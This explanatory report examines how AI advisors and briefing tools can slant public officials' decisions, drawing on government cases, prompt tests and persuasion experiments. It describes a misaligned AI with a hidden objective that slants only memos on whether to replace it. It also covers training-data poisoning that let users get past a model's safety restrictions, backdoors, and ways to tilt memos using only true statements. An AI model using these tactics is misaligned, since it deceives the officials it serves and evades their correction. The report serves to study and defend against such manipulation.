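# Protecting officials' decisions from persuasion by AI advisors and briefing tools

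## How does AI-written advice reach officials?

Public officials base most of their decisions on documents that other people have prepared. A minister reads a short submission, a commander reads an intelligence report, a legislator reads a note from committee staff, and few of them have time to read the underlying material. AI systems now do some of the searching, summarising and drafting for these documents, and some officials also put questions directly to a chatbot. Whoever shapes such documents has some influence over the decisions that follow, so AI-written advice could steer a government, by accident or by design, without anyone in the government noticing.

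Officials here include anyone who makes public decisions or helps prepare them, such as a civil servant or intelligence analyst who writes the first draft. An AI advisor is any AI system whose answers, drafts or summaries inform such a decision, whether a public chatbot or a tool inside an office system. Slant is a systematic bias in what a document selects, stresses or recommends, whether or not anyone intended it.

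### The briefing chain

The briefing chain is the series of steps that turns raw information into the document an official uses to make a decision. Suppose an energy minister has to decide whether an ageing nuclear plant may run for another ten years. An analyst searches for cost studies, safety reports and old ministry papers, selects the dozen that seem to matter, and summarises each. The analyst then uses the summaries to draft a memo with two or three options and a recommendation, and a colleague edits it. Senior staff, lawyers and perhaps the finance ministry approve it before it goes to the minister. Finally, someone briefs the minister aloud for ten minutes, which may be all the minister takes in. Each person works mostly from what the previous one kept, so an omission at the search stage is very hard to notice at the end.

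Several governments have built AI tools for the early steps. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the use of algorithms, studied Germany, Switzerland and Britain in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* and names Redbox in Britain, GovGPT in Switzerland, F13 in Baden-Württemberg and LLMoin in Hamburg. These tools do what public chatbots do, mainly research and summarising, but with better data security and a few office features, such as a command to format material as a Cabinet note. AI tools have since been used for drafting too. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried one, which he did not name, on a pensions bill and found its output astonishing, down to the specific wording.

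The most detailed public plan comes from the CIA. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported that on 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that would be built into its analytic software. They would sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an intelligence report), edit for clarity, and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sound analysis). These tasks cover selection, drafting, editing and part of clearance. Ellis said the tools would not do the thinking for analysts. But starting from a drafted judgment instead of the evidence changes the analyst's job and makes it easier to do badly.

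Clearance ought to catch earlier mistakes. In its AI Playbook, the British government tells its staff to review and validate AI outputs. AlgorithmWatch objects that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. It also cites a worry from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that when staff pass chatbot answers up to senior officials and then to ministers, perhaps nobody along the way weighs the trade-offs or asks why some principles were ranked above others.

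People still give most oral briefings. But an official who asks a chatbot follow-up questions has replaced the briefer with it, and may also have skipped every earlier step.

### Why the public defences do not apply

Democracies have some protection against misleading material in public debate. Fact-checkers examine claims that circulate widely, platforms label AI-generated images and posts, and on some platforms users write and rate short corrections, known as crowd notes, that appear under misleading posts. These protections depend on the public seeing the text. A ministerial memo may have five readers, and secrecy rules often keep it from the public. If it is released at all, that happens long after the decision. A label on a chatbot's output doesn't help much either, because it disappears when someone pastes the text into the ministry's template.

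Moving a fact-checker into the ministry would solve only part of the problem, because fact-checkers test statements one at a time and every statement in a slanted memo can be true. AlgorithmWatch's main complaint about official guidance is that it warns staff about invented facts and discrimination but seldom about output that is accurate but slanted.

Outsiders can see little of what officials ask AI tools. The public registers in the three countries list the tools but not the prompts officials enter. *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. The prompts were seven simple questions, including which podcasts to appear on and why small and medium British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The British government later rejected broader requests of the same kind as "vexatious".

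### How widely governments use it

*AI Integrity*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily. That figure covers AI use in general, so it doesn't measure how much of the advice officials receive involves AI. Other evidence is closer to officials' decisions. Defense One (2026) reported in March that US Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American forces across the Pacific, had integrated AI throughout its headquarters more than a year earlier. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that agencies that use AI to write regulations will find it harder to explain and defend their decisions.

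Many of these are general-purpose chatbots that companies also sell to the public. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that the Department of Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to varying degrees. The Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level federal security authorisation. Officials don't necessarily use the tools available to them, and Wilkinson adds that workers elsewhere in the government have been hard to win over to Grok.

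The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, Ellis said, and that year it used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as the work of AI with no human involvement. Neither outlet identified the report's subject or readers, so how much it mattered is unknown. Ellis expects AI coworkers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and officers managing teams of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) within a decade.

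The AI tools that British officials use change quickly. In the summer of 2025 the government was presenting Redbox as a model for using AI in the civil service, with more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week, or about five messages per user, which does not suggest heavy dependence. By October it was winding Redbox down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini instead, and the Ministry of Justice signed a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. Redbox had been in part a "wrapper", a layer of software around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the change still moved British officials from a tool their own government had shaped to products shaped by vendors.

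The clearest case of a minister using a chatbot to think is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. He told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with AI chatbots, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He dictates loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements can be true only if his thinking about digital policy counts as a private activity. Briefing documents would not record this kind of influence, because it occurs before the minister asks anyone for a memo.

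### President Trump's question to Grok

The best-known case of direct use is President Trump's use of Grok, described in a *Time* profile published on 1 October 2026 and excerpted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). In December 2025, Musk came to the Oval Office for a secret meeting at which Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok's answer was that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. The next month, Trump ordered the mission that seized Maduro. Crowds celebrated in the streets, and officials told *Time* that Trump thought afterwards that Grok was "ingenious".

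A day later, Euronews ran *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026). *Time*'s account is not enough to answer that question. The only source for the exchange is one unnamed official, and Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that *Time* carried no response about it from the White House, Musk or xAI. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and he asked how people would react to a capture, which suggests that the idea of a capture came before Grok's answer. Maduro's unpopularity was also well known, so a human adviser might well have told Trump the same thing. Showing that Grok changed the decision would require knowing what Trump would have done without it, and the story contains no evidence about that.

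The episode matters for two other reasons. First, a head of state asked a commercial product about a military operation, with the product's owner in the room and no analyst, editor or clearing officer in between. Second, the forecast seemed to come true and raised his opinion of the source, so he may give its answers more weight the next time he asks. Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump in late October to demand a briefing on his use of chatbots, arguing among other things that the law treats the exchanges as presidential records.

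A similar, older suspicion is that the Trump administration used a chatbot to calculate the tariffs it announced in April 2025. Outside observers worked out the formula behind the unusual tariff rates and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" a trade deficit. AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, concedes that the link can't be proved. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic. If officials did take the formula from a chatbot, those warnings were lost before it became policy.

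### The misidentified ship

A second American case, often told alongside Grok's, is of a different kind. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, but a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked harder at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

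*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and produced a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which hid the weakness of the analysis by making it look like any other report.

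CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military services have no joint guidelines for catching them.

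This was a factual error by the chatbot, not persuasion. Nobody has suggested that the system was biased towards a boarding, and the people who checked the source could see the mistake. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses through communication, and it can use only true statements. If the report had described the cargo correctly but left out every innocent explanation for it, anyone checking its facts would have found nothing to correct.

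The analyst's lapse is called automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily and discounting evidence against it. The term applies to both errors and slant. Medaglia (2025), whom AlgorithmWatch quotes, describes two forms of it. People act on a finding they should have questioned, or they fail to notice a problem because they assume the system must be right.

### Four origins of slant

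Readers can't tell from a slanted paragraph what caused the slant. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a precaution against careless prompting may do nothing against sabotage.

Most slant is probably accidental, and much of it starts with the prompt. Models tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to want, a tendency called sycophancy. AlgorithmWatch tested this with a prompt that a German policy analyst might write, asking a model to answer two emails about AI regulation and to state in each reply which position the evidence supported better. The emails came from the offices of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and Merz, a Christian Democrat, and both asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office favoured caution about sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence.

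The two emails also described different worries about regulation, so the party label alone may not explain the reversal. AlgorithmWatch calls its tests small-scale and says that similar changes often made no such difference. Still, official guidance often advises staff to add this kind of context, such as which minister a brief is for. An analyst who follows that guidance could unintentionally give ministers different accounts of what the evidence shows.

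In another of the group's tests, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the argument did not fit the foundation's usual position. Many human readers would instead give extra weight to an argument that had persuaded an opponent.

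A vendor or an official can also shape the model on purpose. The developer chooses the training data and the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything, and a ministry that commissions its own tool can add instructions. One current concern about AI in government, according to Wilkinson, is output that follows the political or personal agendas of chatbot-makers. In February 2026, more than 30 civic groups urged the White House budget office to remove xAI's Grok from federal agencies, citing failures of accuracy, neutrality and safety. These complaints are about the product in general and don't show that xAI has tilted its advice to any agency.

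An outside attacker has to get at the model indirectly, or through an insider. IAPS gives an example from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek used that text in training its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. The paper also ranks three things a state could attempt: a general political bias, a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase does), and a model that works for the attacker in many situations without any trigger. IAPS worries least about general bias because standard tests find it fairly easily. That is true of crude propaganda, but a bias confined to one treaty or port contract would be much harder to find, and it would be enough for an attacker who wants a particular decision.

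The last possible origin is a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An aim that users do not know about is called a hidden objective, whether it arose unintentionally or a person planted it. Researchers have begun to build tests for hidden objectives. An AI advisor with a hidden objective would have no reason to slant advice that does not affect that objective. It could give excellent advice on pensions and nuclear plants for years and slant only a few memos, such as one on whether to replace it.

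## How can a briefing mislead without a false statement?

A briefing condenses hundreds of pages into one or two, so the writer has to leave out nearly everything. The result is slanted when the writer's choices keep favouring the same answer. Suppose an AI advisor drafts the energy minister's memo on the ageing nuclear plant and tilts it towards extending the plant's life. The lines quoted below come from this invented memo, and all of them are true.

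### Six ways to tilt a memo

The search for evidence can bias a briefing. Suppose an AI advisor tells a minister that "seven of the nine studies reviewed find that extending the plant's life costs less than replacing it." The advisor found those nine by searching for the benefits of life extension, but it doesn't show the minister its search terms. A search for cost overruns in nuclear refurbishment would have produced a different set of studies.

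A small detail about the user can change which sources a model cites, even when the search results are identical. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same ten search results for each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Hagar then added one sentence about the user, like those chatbots store from earlier conversations. When the sentence named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three sources cited rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user was a Republican moved citations to the right, roughly as if one answer in five had swapped a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect. OpenAI's models cited only about three of the ten sources, so a stated preference often determined whether a source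 appeared at all. The study used election questions, but an office tool that stores a minister's favourite think tank could plausibly favour that think tank's work in the same way.

A briefing can mislead by leaving out something the AI found in its search. For example, a memo might truthfully state, "The plant has met every safety standard in force since 2011," but not mention a stricter standard that takes effect in two years. Nobody has assessed the plant against that new standard.

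A briefing can also mislead through its choice and order of options. Suppose it says, "The minister may close the plant next year, extend its life by ten years, or extend it by twenty." Ten years looks like the compromise, and listing closure first, with its job losses, makes the other two options seem better by comparison. A three-year extension while the country builds replacement capacity might suit the minister better, but the briefing omits it, so the minister would have to think of it without help.

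A default recommendation determines what happens if the minister does nothing. A memo might say, "Unless the minister objects by Friday, officials will open talks with the operator." If the minister is too busy to respond, the talks go ahead. They would not if the memo presented the same facts but required the minister's approval.

Word choice can make two similar probabilities look far apart. For example, a briefing based on a 55% chance of lower bills and a 45% chance of major repairs might read, "Lower bills are likely, although major repairs cannot be ruled out." Each phrase is defensible on its own, but few readers would guess that the two chances are only ten points apart.

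Finally, the memo can include only weak counterarguments, such as "Opponents note that the cooling towers spoil the view and that some residents dislike living near the plant." It omits the strongest objection, that repairs could cost more than a new gas plant, yet the minister comes away feeling that both sides were heard. Including a weak objection may even make the memo more persuasive than including none. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to admit a weakness before presenting a case's strengths, because audiences may take the admission as a sign of honesty. Models may also narrow the range of arguments without anyone intending it. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared model-written responses with essays from debate forums in the *New York Times* and *Boston Review*, and concluded, in its subtitle, that models "flatten" public debate.

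Human drafters have always been able to do all of this, and AlgorithmWatch concedes that bias and hidden influence are old problems in government. Experiments can measure how much such choices sway real readers. Economic theory addresses how much an advisor can sway a reader who makes no mistakes.

### Persuading a perfectly rational official

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an advisor can often change the decision of someone who reasons perfectly and knows that the advisor wants a particular outcome. Their example was a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to put before a judge, but the same numbers apply to a security briefing.

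An official thinks a threat is 30% likely to be real and will act only if the probability reaches 50%, so without further information the official won't act. The advisor wants action whether or not the threat is real. The advisor may choose which analysis to run but must report its result truthfully. A perfect analysis would flag only real threats, so the official would act 30% of the time. The official would act more often if the advisor chose a less accurate analysis that always flags a real threat but also flags a non-existent one with probability 3/7.

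Picture 100 such cases. In 30 of them the threat is real, and the analysis flags all 30. In the other 70 there is no threat, and the analysis flags three sevenths of those, which makes another 30. So the official sees 60 flags, and half of them are correct. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(real, given a flag) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

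That just reaches the official's threshold, so the official acts on every flag, or 60% of the time, instead of never. (This assumes that an official exactly at the threshold acts. If not, a false-alarm rate slightly below 3/7 would be enough.) In the remaining 40% of cases, the official is certain that there is no threat.

The official is reasoning correctly here. Their belief is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, which averages to the original 30%. Bayes's rule requires that average, but the advisor can choose how the beliefs spread around it. The advisor does best by putting as many cases as possible exactly at the threshold. The remaining cases fall to zero, but the official would not have acted in those anyway. In general, if the official starts at probability p and acts only at a higher threshold t or above, the advisor can get them to act in at most p/t of cases.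 With the same 30% starting belief, an official who required 75% certainty would act in at most 40% of cases.

If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the official gains nothing from the advisor's analysis. An official who never acts is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the analysis, the official is right in the 40 cleared cases and 30 of the 60 flagged ones, also 70 in total. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra evidence would help the official, because a flag leaves the official indifferent between acting and not acting.

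### When the official doesn't know how the analysis was chosen

The result assumes that the official and the advisor both start from 30%, that the official updates correctly and has no other information, and that the advisor cannot change or hide what the analysis finds. Most importantly, it assumes that the official knows how the analysis works, including its 3/7 rate of false alarms. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under these conditions no other way of communicating would serve the advisor better, so 60% is a ceiling.

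Officials who read an AI-drafted memo will often not know how readily its analysis flags threats, because they may not see the prompt, the search terms or the discarded drafts. Suppose an official assumes that the analysis raises false alarms 5% of the time, when it actually flags 90% of non-existent threats. Each flag then raises the official's belief that the threat is real to about 90%, when it should be 32%. The ceiling on persuasion no longer applies, and the briefing does real harm.

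| What the official has | Acts, per 100 cases | Right, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect analysis | 30 | 100 |
| The advisor's analysis, false-alarm rate known (3/7) | 60 | 70 |
| A worse analysis, false-alarm rate unknown (90%, assumed 5%) | 93 | 37 |

An official who handled many such cases might become suspicious, since an analysis with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 34 cases in 100, not 93. But an official may face a decision about a war or a power plant only once.

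The advisor can also choose among analyses after seeing their results. Suppose an analysis catches every real threat but raises a false alarm in 20% of cases where there is no threat. The advisor runs five independent versions, picks one that raised a flag, and truthfully writes in the memo that an analysis flagged the threat. If there is no threat, the chance that at least one of the five raises a flag is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The official, who thinks there was only one analysis, puts the probability of a threat at 68% and acts. The correct figure is 39%, which is too low to justify acting.

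Hiding results would not work on a rational official who knew which analyses the advisor had run, because the official would assume that a missing result was a bad one. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the official has this knowledge, an advisor who can hide results but not falsify them does no better than one who reports everything. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) drops the assumption of such knowledge for any further analyses, which the official sees only if the advisor discloses them.

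*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a reader who cannot tell how much data an advisor had or whether the advisor left any out. The advisor's best strategy is roughly to exaggerate the claim and then supply a large body of true data, selected to look as it would if the claim were right. Advisors with more data to choose from do better, even if they learn nothing from the extra data. AI makes searches and analyses easy to run, so an AI advisor would usually have plenty of data to choose from.

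*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites recent experiments as support for "insufficient skepticism" about selected evidence, meaning that people correct for the selection, but not enough.

But slanting the evidence doesn't always help the persuader. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who funds studies to influence a politician, where the politician picks a point on a scale instead of answering yes or no. The lobbyist generally does best to fund either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending on how closely the lobbyist's wishes match the public interest. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if industries fund slanted studies anyway, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be able to distort the results, or the example may be too simple. Yes-or-no decisions, such as the choice to board the Chinese ship, are more exposed to slant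 because a small change in belief can reverse them.

Language models can take the advisor's role in this kind of game. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims taken from debate websites and similar collections, and measured how far another model's stance moved. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 moved it further. They also trained a small model by rewarding it for successful persuasion, after which it performed comparably to much larger models. Cheng and You describe the skill as selective revelation without deception, but the reward depended on the reader's response, not on whether the messages were true. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can learn to persuade than that they can persuade honestly.

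### AlgorithmWatch's prompt tests

An AI advisor can produce slanted answers without a preference for any particular outcome. In AlgorithmWatch's email test, a model gave opposite readings of the evidence in its replies to the offices of Saskia Esken and Friedrich Merz. A single prompt was used for both replies, and its instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient may have encouraged the reversal. AlgorithmWatch does not present this as a universal pattern, and in some of its tests the chatbot detected that the prompt called for support of a particular assumption.

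A much larger experiment shows more clearly when answers follow the user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking their question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's view, xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking. This suggests that briefings are most at risk on contested questions, which are also the ones that tend to reach ministers. Grok 3 also accommodated liberal users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 did not, so a ministry can't rely on tests of an earlier version.

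AlgorithmWatch tested how Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, scored an argument for nuclear power when its named source changed. The argument scored 0.72 with no source named, 0.78 under the name of the ETH Zurich institute, and 0.58 under the Swiss Energy Foundation's, so the foundation's name was associated with the larger change. Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch piece, gives the full record in the October 2026 revision of the technical paper behind it.

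The revision also weakens the result. Claude gave all seven ratings in one conversation, so the later ones may have depended on the earlier ones. An earlier version of the paper wrongly described the ratings as independent, and Loi has withdrawn the effect sizes calculated from them. The rating did not change in 8 of the 26 test runs. In one of those, a German run, the same model gave 0.75 seven times to a nuclear argument that began with the same words.

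When ratings moved, the direction was hard to predict. The nuclear argument's score fell when the prompt attributed it to an unlikely source. But in another run, an argument for loosening Germany's constitutional borrowing limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the prompt attributed it to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for strict budgets. This time the model counted the apparent change of mind in the argument's favor.

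For a stronger test, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, Loi then registered the plan in advance and collected the ratings in separate requests. The test produced 2,976 usable ratings from five chat systems and one automated evaluator. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI an average of 0.36 when the prompt attributed it to the antiwar group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it named the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores, so the effect must depend on the combination of source and argument. Three of the chat systems, including Sol, shifted by more than 0.05 in at least one comparison on Swiss nuclear energy, while the older GPT-4o stayed below that level on every pair tested.

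Other researchers have found source effects in some settings but not in others. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings from four models. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and at 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". That case was extreme. Across all topics, the Chinese attribution lowered the same model's agreement by about 6 points. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that models' ratings of an argument's logic stayed stable whether the label credited a human, an AI or both, while human readers' ratings of flawed arguments shifted. The two studies' results for models may differ because the labels in the second gave no hint of which side the author might be on.

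Considering the source is sometimes reasonable. Loi argues that when a reader cannot verify a claim directly, who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it are real evidence. But Claude's score seems to have mixed three questions: whether the foundation made the argument, whether the foundation is credible, and whether the argument is good. An official who sees only the score of 0.58 can't tell how each question was answered.

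### Why fact-checking misses it

Every line of the nuclear memo would pass a fact-check, and so would the statement that an analysis flagged the threat, even in the version where the official is right only 37 times in 100. To find the fault, a fact-checker would need the search terms, the rejected studies, the false-alarm rate and the number of analyses the advisor ran, none of which are in the memo.

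Some of the most influential statements are judgments, such as "better supported, with medium confidence" or a score of 0.58, and a checker has no record to compare them with. A reviewer could approve each of the two email replies separately, because the contradiction appears only when someone reads them together. In a real ministry or parliament, each office would probably see only its own reply. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help much either, since Loi warns that a model's written reasons need not match the process that produced the answer.

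AlgorithmWatch concludes that officials need more than simple fact-checking, and it supports proposals that they ask the same question in several ways. Doing so would have exposed the email reversal, but it would not reveal a study that the model always leaves out.

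## How far can AI advice move an official?

No published trial has given serving officials slanted AI advice over weeks or months and tracked their decisions. The closest evidence comes from experiments on members of the public, students and cadets, and from older research on how policymakers read studies. The largest of these experiments measured how far one conversation could change a stranger's mind, and AI outperformed every group of human persuaders the researchers recruited.

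### One conversation with a persuasive AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement beyond that group's. They instructed the AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, to persuade by supplying information.

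The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited roughly the top tenth back to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A British fundraising firm supplied professional canvassers.

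| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI persuaders moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. A 13-point shift could reverse the decision of an official who is slightly against a proposal, but not of one who is firmly against it.

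Knowing the subject gave limited protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public, and a nuclear engineer in an energy ministry knows far more about reactors than a well-informed voter does. The experiment can't show whether AI's lead would keep shrinking at that level of expertise.

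The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Talking to Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fading on this scale would limit a campaign that needs voters to remember its arguments on election day. It protects officials less, because a minister may approve a contract or a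 military order the same afternoon, and that decision remains in force after the persuasion has faded.

### Why AI did better than the debaters

The AI persuaders' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the elite debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. In two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then used more facts but were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI in that experiment still led by 4.1 points. The researchers also limited some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. These persuaders had no lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0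 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims also persuaded more. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and how much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually did. The researchers could not establish why more claims persuade. People may add the claims up, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular reader.

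This result suggests that AI may have little advantage over a skilled human drafter in a two-page memo, which has room for only so many claims whoever writes it. The advantage could return when an official questions a chatbot at length, as Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, says he does for an hour or two on many days. Even the slowed AI moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as a coached debating champion did. Most analysts who draft memos aren't trying to win a debate. If a slanted AI draft replaces the work of an analyst who was trying to be fair, an official faces much more persuasion, even if the AI is no more persuasive than a good human advocate.

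AI advisors seem to move people less when nobody has instructed the AI to push for one outcome. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and also more sycophantic, but average donations did not differ between the groups. Hackenburg's AI had instructions to raise donations, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. The advice could also have led some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the averages equal. In either case, how convincing an official finds an advisor is a poor measure of whether the advisor has changed the decision.

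### A slanted summary

Most briefings are documents, and an experiment on search engines comes closer to that format. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from those results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

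The summaries added no facts to the page, but they moved attitudes in the direction of their slant by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also shifted support for restrictive policies. Summaries that stressed benefits had no clear effect on policy support, but the difference between the two types could be due to chance.

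Summaries of benefits had more effect on people less familiar with the topic, but familiarity did not clearly reduce the effect of summaries of harms. Participants who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade. If officials respond the same way, a briefing that exaggerates a danger may influence specialists as well as newcomers.

The participants had the opposing evidence on the same screen. A minister who reads only the memo would not have it, so the same slant could do more damage. But participants typically finished the study in under five minutes and had nothing at stake, and Xu and colleagues measured their attitudes immediately afterwards. A careful official with an hour might well notice that a summary covered only one side.

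### Competing advice on a city forecast

Officials usually hear from more than one advisor. To study how people combine advice, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager for a university course assignment. The players forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, saw one or two recommended numbers, and then gave a final forecast. The researchers fixed the recommendations in advance and labelled each one as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

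When the city's AI was the only source, players moved about 65% of the way from their own forecast to its recommendation. The figure was 55% for both the personal assistant and the human expert. With so few players, the difference could easily be chance. The human expert never appeared alongside an AI, so the experiment doesn't show which people follow when the two disagree.

In some rounds the players saw recommendations from both AI systems. Their final forecasts then gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's AI, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast. Suppose a player first guesses 400 applications, the city's AI recommends 600 and the assistant recommends 500. The weights imply a final forecast of

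0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 600 + 0.28 × 500 = 502.

If the city's AI raised its recommendation by 100, the final forecast would rise by 37 with a second source and by about 65 if the city's AI were the only source. The comparison is rough because the forecasting tasks differed, but it suggests that a second source reduces a slanted source's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

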